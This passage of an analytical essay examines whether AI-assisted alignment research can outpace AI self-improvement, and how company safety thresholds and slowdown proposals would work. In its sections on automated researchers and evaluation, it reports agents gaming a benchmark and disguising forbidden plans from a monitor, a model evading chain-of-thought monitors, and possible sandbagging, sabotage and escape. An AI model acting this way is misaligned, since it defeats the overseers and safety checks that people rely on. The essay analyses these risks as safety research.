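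Events in 2026 partly support the argument. Only a few companies still lead the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. But reaching powerful systems early has not yet led to slow progress, since METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The argument also depends on AI assistants doing much of the alignment research during takeoff, with each generation helping to align the next.

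## Can AI systems do alignment research fast enough?

Each generation of AI can help align the next only if AI speeds up alignment research enough to finish the work before AI becomes too dangerous to correct. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make its successors safe. If AI transforms capability research while alignment still depends on slow, scarce human researchers, Carlsmith expects disaster, unless alignment turns out to be easy or companies hold back for a long time.

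### What AI would do, and who would check it

OpenAI has set dates for part of this plan. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

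OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher planned for March 2028, could work on alignment as well as capabilities. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. People at the company now choose the questions and judge the results. If AI started choosing the questions, people would mostly just judge the results.

OpenAI's former "superalignment" team wanted to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, called such a system a minimum viable product, or MVP, for alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since people who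 could build the superintelligence on their own could also build the MVP and then have much faster help with the remaining work.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days | Choose the questions, correct the work and interpret the results |
| Alignment MVP | All the thinking in alignment research, at the level of top experts | May still evaluate the work and step in when they find a problem |
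| Hand-off | Runs the research and ensures that it is safe and sound | Nothing that the safety or quality of the research depends on |

OpenAI's 2028 target is for a researcher that works under human supervision, so it isn't a date for hand-off.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sketches how control might pass to AI one generation at a time. People and the current AI study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to judge its own successor. Small chances of error add up. If each judgement had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time.

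Carlsmith thinks the best time to use AI for alignment research is a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but safeguards still keep it from being able to disempower humanity. A pause at that point would allow more research than an equally long pause earlier. But he acknowledges that the sweet spot may not exist, or that AI may pass through it too quickly. A sweet spot that covered six months of progress at the old pace would last 18 days if AI progress had become ten times faster.

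### How much faster does alignment research have to become?

Suppose that without AI's help, researchers would develop dangerous capabilities in five years and finish the necessary alignment work in ten. Alignment would then come five years too late.

If AI makes capability research c times as fast and alignment research a times as fast, dangerous capability arrives after 5/c years and alignment finishes after 10/a years. Alignment finishes first only if its speed-up is more than twice that of capability research (a > 2c).

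Speeding up capability research and alignment research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose dangerous capability is five years away and alignment would take ten. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, dangerous capability arrives in six months and alignment takes a year. The gap shrinks from five years to six months, so a six-month pause in capability research would be enough to close it, provided that AI kept working on alignment during the pause.

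Some work, such as long trials, deliberation and lawmaking, can't be hurried. Suppose one of the ten years of alignment work is of this kind and can't overlap with the rest. If AI speeds up the other nine years of work by a factor of a, alignment takes 1 + 9/a years.

| Speed-up of capability research | Time until dangerous capability | Alignment speed-up needed if AI can hurry all the work | Speed-up needed on the other nine years if one can't be hurried |
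|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | More than 2 times | More than 2.25 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 years | More than 4 times | More than 6 times |
| 4 times | 15 months | More than 8 times | More than 36 times |
| 5 times | 1 year | More than 10 times | No speed-up is enough |
| 10 times | 6 months | More than 20 times | No speed-up is enough |

Starting the slow work early would help, because a long trial can run alongside other research. Capability research also has slow parts, such as training runs and building chip factories. If one of capability research's five years also couldn't be shortened, the two fixed years would cancel, and the rest of the alignment work would need a speed-up 2.25 times as large as the rest of the capability work.

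The speed-up required also depends on when AI becomes useful for alignment research. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capability research well before it can do much for safety. In the last row of the table, alignment researchers have six months to do 10 years of work, so they need to go 20 times as fast. If AI became useful for alignment three months later than for capability research, they would do three months of work at normal speed and have to fit the other 9.75 years into the remaining three months, which requires a speed-up of 39 times.

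METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before would put Anthropic in the table's second row, but it does not show whether alignment research there has become four times as fast.

### Would a slow takeoff rescue the plan?

If the returns to self-improvement are small because AI isn't very good at research, AI will probably add little to alignment research too. If it makes capability and alignment research both 20% faster, dangerous capability arrives after 4.2 years and alignment research finishes after 8.3 years. People have far more time than with a tenfold speed-up, but they still finish only half the alignment work before dangerous capability arrives.

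A slow takeoff helps with alignment work that can't be sped up. Suppose that without AI's help, alignment would take four years, including one year of work that can't be sped up, and dangerous capability would arrive in five. If AI doubled the speed of capability research and the rest of the alignment work, alignment would be finished just as dangerous capability arrived, after two and a half years. If AI sped up both by the same larger factor, alignment would finish too late.

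Small returns could also come with a better ratio of alignment progress to capability progress, depending on why they are small. If capability research is short of chips for experiments, extra AI labour won't speed it up much. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power, so the same labour might speed up alignment research more. Suppose that labour has 50% of the weight in capability research and 80% in alignment research, that experiments make up the rest, and that labour can partly replace experiments in both. A hundredfold increase in labour would then make capability research 10 times as fast and alignment research about 40 times as fast. That ratio of about four is twice what the first example requires.

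The advantage might not last. Carlsmith points out that if the usual way of training models produced schemers, researchers might have to experiment with different ways of training from scratch, which takes a lot of computing power.

### What automated alignment researchers have done so far

In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, AI agents clearly beat human researchers on one alignment problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people supervising future AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability.

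Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods for an alignment task and scored 0.23. After five more days, Claude agents scored 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But both models in the test were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

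*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the fullest test so far. The researchers gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce in small open models. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results before trying again.

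Chen and colleagues guarded against methods that only appeared to work. For each problem, agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on test questions. A separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

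For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the longer simulated conversations they used as an audit. But the improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, a full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

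For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. The experiment therefore shows that agents are good at searching through many methods quickly, but not that they would beat a researcher with a few weeks and the same equipment.

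Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the real plan, using Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the early model had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also used the same audit to choose its solution, so the 65% score probably overstates how well that solution worked.

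These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the ratio, because the agents did well at the part of alignment research that most resembles capability research, where someone can try a change and see whether a score improves. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* makes the broader point that many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering. An AI that is good at such tasks will tend to speed up both alignment and capability research.

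Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Harder failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. In 48 hours, an agent could complete at most 96 half-hour training runs one after another, but only one two-day run. New kinds of failure have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve.

### Are alignment results harder to check?

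Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they only check whether a number went up. In the second, which he calls normal science and which includes most biology, they have to interpret experiments, but further experiments can prove them wrong. In the third, conceptual research, such as philosophy or judging whether a safety plan covers every danger, they can only think and argue. Capability research is largely of the first two kinds, while alignment research includes more conceptual work, which people have a poor record of evaluating.

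This could make the ratio much worse. Suppose AI makes measurable work 20 times as fast but can't help with conceptual work. If 90% of capability research and 60% of alignment research is measurable, capability research becomes 6.9 times as fast and alignment research only 2.3 times as fast. In the original example, dangerous capability would arrive in about nine months, while alignment would take more than four years.

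If people have to review every result, and a review takes a fifth as long as doing the work themselves, AI can make alignment research at most five times as fast. A company could go faster by reviewing less, but it would miss more mistakes.

A test in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (October 2026) supports the concern that research is harder to automate than software. When the instructions listed every requirement, AI agents completed an average of 89.1% of software tasks but only 49.0% of research tasks. When the instructions omitted some requirements, agents that broke one in a software task often saw an error, but a research program could use the wrong control group and still run without an error. The tasks weren't specifically about alignment, so the result may also apply to parts of capability research.

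Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI is trying to. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested.

Many studies can also share one hidden flaw. Suppose people initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the estimated chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Papers from copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

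Other sciences have recovered from such errors. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. In alignment, releasing a dangerous AI could be the experiment that exposes the error. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that people can always eventually judge capability research by an objective measure, such as revenue.

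Carlsmith replies that companies need to solve much of this problem anyway. An AI that cheats on its tests or flatters its users is also a poor capability researcher, so evaluation problems would slow down capability research as well as alignment research. He also thinks people could first automate the experimental part of alignment research and use it to learn how to check the rest. For example, physicists who can't do string theory themselves could try to reproduce recent results in that field with an AI's help. If they succeeded, that would be some evidence that the same method could help people judge other work beyond their abilities.

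This reply is persuasive for mistakes that also cost companies money, but weaker for conceptual errors in a safety assessment, which a company might not discover until after it released the model. Carlsmith concedes that a failed training run usually wastes only time, whereas people may not get to repeat a failed safety assessment. He also worries that companies might solve the evaluation problem too late in an intelligence explosion to use the solution.

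### Could the researchers themselves be misaligned?

An AI with harmful goals could sabotage alignment research, hold back its best ideas, or pass its goals on to a successor it trained. Carlsmith adds that peer review is a poor guide here, because scientists have rarely had to check work from colleagues trying to make the whole project fail.

Some critics conclude that using AI for alignment research is circular, since people would need aligned AI before they could trust it with the work. By early 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter. Carlsmith answers that the first AIs to do alignment research don't need to be superintelligent, and that less capable AIs might not scheme. If they did, people might detect the scheming and train it away. As a last resort, people could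 block a scheming AI's opportunities to escape and use it only for work they could check thoroughly. Carlsmith calls this option "quite scary" and would rather look for another plan first.

Chen and colleagues checked their own experiment for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its problem, and Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a successful method.

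The low figure is mildly reassuring, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The reviewer was also the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 had shown that an AI monitor can accept another model's bad reasoning. The 2.4% therefore includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised, and the true share could be higher.

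### Would companies assign the computing power?

Even a trustworthy automated researcher helps only if a company puts it to work on alignment. Carlsmith lists inadequate investment among his main practical worries, and the only solution he offers is to invest enough.

According to OpenAI's figures, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models between 20 July and 6 August 2026 went to testing safety and security improvements. On 7 August the company restricted Astra further because of its possible cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for those experiments fell by 59%, while use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concludes that researchers will naturally find other uses for computing power that new controls free up. A company can therefore move resources to safety quickly when it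 decides to, but restricting one model doesn't by itself move them there.

The required shift might not be enormous. Suppose that 5% of a company's research labour goes to alignment and the rest to capabilities, and that output in each field rises with the square root of labour. For alignment to speed up by twice as large a factor as capabilities, its labour would have to grow by four times as large a factor. Alignment's share of labour would then rise from 5% to about 17%. If alignment work were harder to automate than capabilities work, the share would have to be larger.

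Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that research on alignment and interpretability can also improve capabilities. That makes the research easier to fund but less useful for helping alignment research outpace capability research. If a discovery made alignment research twice as fast and capability research one and a half times as fast, alignment research would speed up by only a third relative to capability research.

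## What do safety thresholds and proposals to slow AI assume?

A company that can't speed up alignment research enough can still slow down capability research, provided it notices in time that AI progress is speeding up. Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that set thresholds at which they should take more precautions. Most concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A few concern AI research, and some of those depend on how fast AI is improving.

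### Why companies watch the pace

Companies assess their models at intervals, so faster progress means models change more between assessments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute triples between tests held six months apart. If the pace doubled, it would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold between tests.

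A company can reduce this problem by testing after a set amount of progress. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic reassessed its models whenever effective compute had quadrupled, or after six months of improvements following the initial training. Effective compute quadruples in 7.6 months at the pace in the example, and in 3.8 months at double that pace. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra published analysis within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Tying assessments to progress keeps the gaps short, but the people who write and check the analyses have to work faster as AI improves faster.

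Fast progress can also create several dangers at once, including some that nobody has a test for. OpenAI raised a similar concern in its first safety framework in 2023, warning that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*).

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to AI automating the research.

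An acceleration counts as dramatic only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

That last condition makes the threshold depend on the returns to self-improvement. A sudden supply of AI labour can double the pace for a while even when returns are small. If Anthropic expected such a burst to fade, it could conclude that the threshold had not been met.

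Anthropic's July 2026 revision made the dependence clearer. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI restores it to the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count this case, because the other causes of slowdown might keep offsetting AI's help. It wrote that it wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has found this hard to define.

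The choice makes sense for a threshold about acceleration, but it means that a laboratory could come to rely on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic would have to cover that case with its separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sabotage something important.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). ETV Bharat reports that METR, which also saw the private version and other unpublished data, found that the public report understated the acceleration. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. Anthropic's July policy has no threshold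 by that name, but Anthropic wrote in it that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up then rose. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the later figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. In early November, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned stock-market listing to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal reasons to mention even unlikely risks in such a filing, so "may" is weak evidence, but "imminently" is harder to dismiss as routine caution.

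METR published its estimate of 1.9 times a few days later. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on three judgements.

The result depends most on the baseline. METR compared the past year's pace with Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

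The measurement is also imprecise. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress means an 81-fold increase in effective compute in a year. A 1.9-fold speedup would mean a 65-fold increase, and METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to increases of 27-fold to about 470-fold. If the threshold were exactly 2, these data couldn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. But Anthropic can also count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, which makes it easier to say that the company has crossed the threshold.

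The remaining judgement is what counts as automation. Anthropic excludes acceleration from having more compute, but the chips that run its AI researchers could count as either extra compute or automation. Automation seems the more natural reading, since Anthropic wants to know whether AI is building better AI.

The analysis McCandlish promised in November is also meant to assess where Anthropic stands relative to the policy, which he is responsible for carrying out. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a decision by the end of that month. Its next full Risk Report is due by February 2027 under its own schedule.

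Anthropic's February 2026 report gives some reason to want an outside opinion. By then, the company's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that its models fell short of the threshold.

### What would happen after a crossing

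Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to attempt ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong case that even governments couldn't steal its models and that its AI has no dangerous goals, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

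Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with an equally capable model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

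A company's promise to wait while in the lead applies only until its rivals catch up. With a six-month lead, the company could wait at most about six months, and it might need longer to make its case for safety.

The threshold's most definite effect is on outside review. If a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish their criticism. Similar scrutiny is otherwise mostly voluntary, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can request it.

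In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls an earlier version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people who apply them.

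### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached High for AI self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model reached Critical if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept that up for several months.

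Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also separated acceleration from automation. One level was AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and an early 2025 version gave twice as fast as an example. The other was AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. Both companies revise these documents, so the table compares Anthropic's 2026 wording with older wording from the others.

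| Company | Threshold for ability | Threshold for pace | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Twice the fastest earlier rate, with further acceleration likely | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High: an engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: superhuman research scientist | Critical: five times the 2024 pace for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: stop development until adequate safeguards exist |
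| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Could automate any team improving AI | Substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger protection against theft of models; safety review, including for large internal uses |

Because of these differences, a laboratory that accelerated to exactly twice its old pace could be at Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's Critical level. If its pace then doubled every six months, it would reach five times the old pace about eight months later. OpenAI's framework has the firmer consequence, but that consequence would take effect later.

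On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the tests behind that assessment. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the finding, including that the smaller Sol model did not reach High. An internal model may have met the threshold earlier.

*2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that in one of the tests, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 42.87%, compared with 14.59% for Sol. That made training about 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's. This shows that Astra is good at a well-specified part of AI research, but not how much faster OpenAI as a whole is improving its models or whether that pace will keep rising.

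Google DeepMind has said less about its position. therandomarchivist reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up Google's training and releases over the next year. Neither man gave a measurement to compare with a threshold.

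### The proposals to slow down

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready. Fortune (2026) described their post as a call for an industry-wide pause, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* described it as a weaker call to keep open the option of slowing or pausing. The difference matters because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely can still want that option.

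In an essay on 12 September, Amodei took up the idea of a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He asked AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and attributed recent advances mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported the call.

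Amodei's first step is useful whatever the returns are, because evaluators can help find out what they are. Coordinating the pace, however, assumes that companies still control what is driving progress. If progress comes mostly from more chips, companies can slow down by buying fewer, but if it comes mostly from AI labour on chips they already own, they also have to limit how much research their AI systems do.

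On 28 September, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They estimate that a company whose AI reached expert level at research could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). In one of their scenarios, a year of advances happens within weeks. They accept that limited computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or difficulties with automation could prevent much of this.

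Proposals to slow AI ask governments to learn more about how far companies have automated their research, and to create ways of pausing or slowing it if necessary. Companies would have to report incidents, admit independent evaluators and meet safety requirements when testing powerful systems. These proposals assume only that high returns are possible and that governments couldn't build such controls quickly enough after an intelligence explosion began. For example, a government that needs a year to set up the power to order a pause would be too late if AI progress became ten times faster within six months.

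In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists restrictions that laws, industry standards or company policies could impose: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capabilities may increase each month, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches to recursive self-improvement. He doesn't work out the details or say which he prefers. The effects of these restrictions would differ greatly as returns changed.

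A monthly speed limit could be set at the old pace in Anthropic's example, about 20% growth in effective compute a month. If returns are small and companies add chips and staff no faster than before, they might never reach the limit. Without the limit, effective compute would grow by 44% a month at double the old pace, and more than sixfold a month at ten times the old pace. Higher returns therefore mean that a company gives up more progress by obeying the limit and could gain more by cheating.

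Compulsory pauses tighten automatically as research gets faster. Suppose a company has to stop capability research for three months each time effective compute quadruples.

| Pace of research while it is allowed | Time to quadruple effective compute | Time including the pause | Overall pace, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 7.6 months | 10.6 months | 0.7 times |
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 6.8 months | 1.1 times |
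| 10 times | 0.8 months | 3.8 months | 2 times |
| Unlimited | Almost none | 3 months | 2.5 times |

Even unlimited research speed could then make overall progress only two and a half times as fast as before. But companies lose almost 30% of their progress when AI isn't accelerating at all. The calculation assumes that research stops. If a company pauses only its large training runs and lets its AI systems keep looking for better algorithms, it could put three months of discoveries into the next model and make a larger jump.

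Proposals to slow AI progress by banning some approaches, such as letting AI plan and build its successor without people, assume that companies need those approaches to go faster. METR found that most of Anthropic's speed-up still comes from AI assisting people, so such a ban would have left most of the speed-up in place.

### What could an outsider check?

Each proposal needs different evidence, and little of it is public.

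| Restriction | What an outsider would need to see | How a company could still evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a large training run | Records of what the company's chips are doing | Improve algorithms during the delay and catch up afterwards |
| Monthly speed limit | Dated test scores for unreleased models | Choose tests on which progress looks slow |
| Pause at a capability level | The same scores, and proof that research has stopped | Continue the research under another name |
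| Meaningful human control | Records of who planned, approved and reviewed experiments | Have people approve work that they haven't understood |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring records from inside the company | Fail to look for incidents |

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can obtain much of this evidence if a company cooperates. But checking it takes time. METR published its criticism of the August Risk Report in November, almost three months after the report came out. If AI progresses at double the old pace, a delay that long covers what used to be nearly six months of progress.

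Companies could publish more of the data themselves. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Its monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 decisions, or over 21,000 in a month. In one week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety work. Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish similar figures, but there is no standard method for producing them, and Anthropic used AI to evaluate some of the work.

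Test scores could also mislead evaluators, because an AI that recognised a test could deliberately do badly and make a laboratory look further from a threshold than it was. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Evaluators therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as how much compute a company used to reach a given result.

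### Is slowing down worth the cost?

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to restrict the ordinary use of AI in research. He compares this to the climate movement, parts of which went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. He writes that progress in AI could bring new materials and a revolution in medicine, and that AI is finding software flaws that hostile governments may already know about. A ban on using AI to improve AI would also hamper the safety work that companies do with AI.

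This is a strong argument against a general ban, but most of the proposals above don't ask for one. Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. He supports embedded evaluators, audits, strong security and the disclosure of worrying incidents, even if they did no harm. That covers much of what Hinton and his colleagues ask for. The main disagreement is over speed limits and pauses, which would restrict ordinary AI assistance if it made progress too fast.

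Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion gives less guidance on whether to slow AI, and he accepts that even weak recursion could make the best systems significantly more dangerous. Even if people planned the research that produced a new ability, hospitals or software companies might still need two years to prepare for it. A limit on pace could still do more harm than good, depending on how much people would accomplish with the extra time.

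Another objection is that a company that slows down alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to pause regardless of what others do. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

This objection is stronger when returns are high, because a six-month lead then becomes a growing gap in capability. A company that paused for six months and let its rival draw level would lose a large advantage. When returns are small, the lead shrinks to almost nothing in capability, so the company would lose very little by pausing. A single company would therefore find a pause hardest to accept when returns are high, which is also when people most need the time.

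An agreement among the leading companies would answer much of the objection, and the support for Amodei's essay makes such an agreement seem less far-fetched than it did a year ago. But a company that supports a slowdown gives up nothing until it has to delay a product. Each company would also need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement, and if returns are high, even a few months of secret research could be reason enough to break it. Embedded evaluators could detect some cheating at the companies that admit them, but they could not monitor a company or country outside the agreement.

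The US government could impose common rules on American companies, but Trump opposes the slowdown, as does Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips. The administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves on safety. Self-regulation avoids the harms that Ball fears and lets companies change their rules quickly as they learn. But it is a weak answer to the race argument, since Anthropic says it doesn't promise more because it can't control what its competitors do. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough, ideally under similar rules in different countries. For now, each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and Anthropic was considering that question in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public.

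## What changes in the plans if returns are small or negative?

Thresholds for sudden acceleration matter much less if the returns to self-improvement are small. Progress then depends on the chips, money and human staff that companies put in. A government could forecast progress by counting those inputs and slow it by limiting them.

Some people think the leading companies are already in this position. After METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, sceptics replied that the company's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster, as Ball recounts in *Iron Makes Iron*. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it falls short by less than a factor of two. Both estimates came out before METR's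 report. Even with returns this small, Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

### Governing AI through chips

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year and a thousandfold in a little over three years. Suppose algorithms improve this fast only because research staff and research chips triple too. If a power shortage or a legal limit then kept every input from more than doubling each year, algorithmic efficiency would also only double. Effective compute would grow fourfold a year, and the thousandfold increase would take five years. With high returns, the limit would slow growth much less, because better algorithms would let companies keep running more AI researchers on the chips they already owned.

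Chip holdings would also indicate who was likely to lead. *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that once AI does all the research, companies have much the same labour, so a trailing company with more chips should eventually overtake the leader. The post adds that a leader far enough ahead in software could probably use its lead to get more chips, but small returns make such a lead unlikely.

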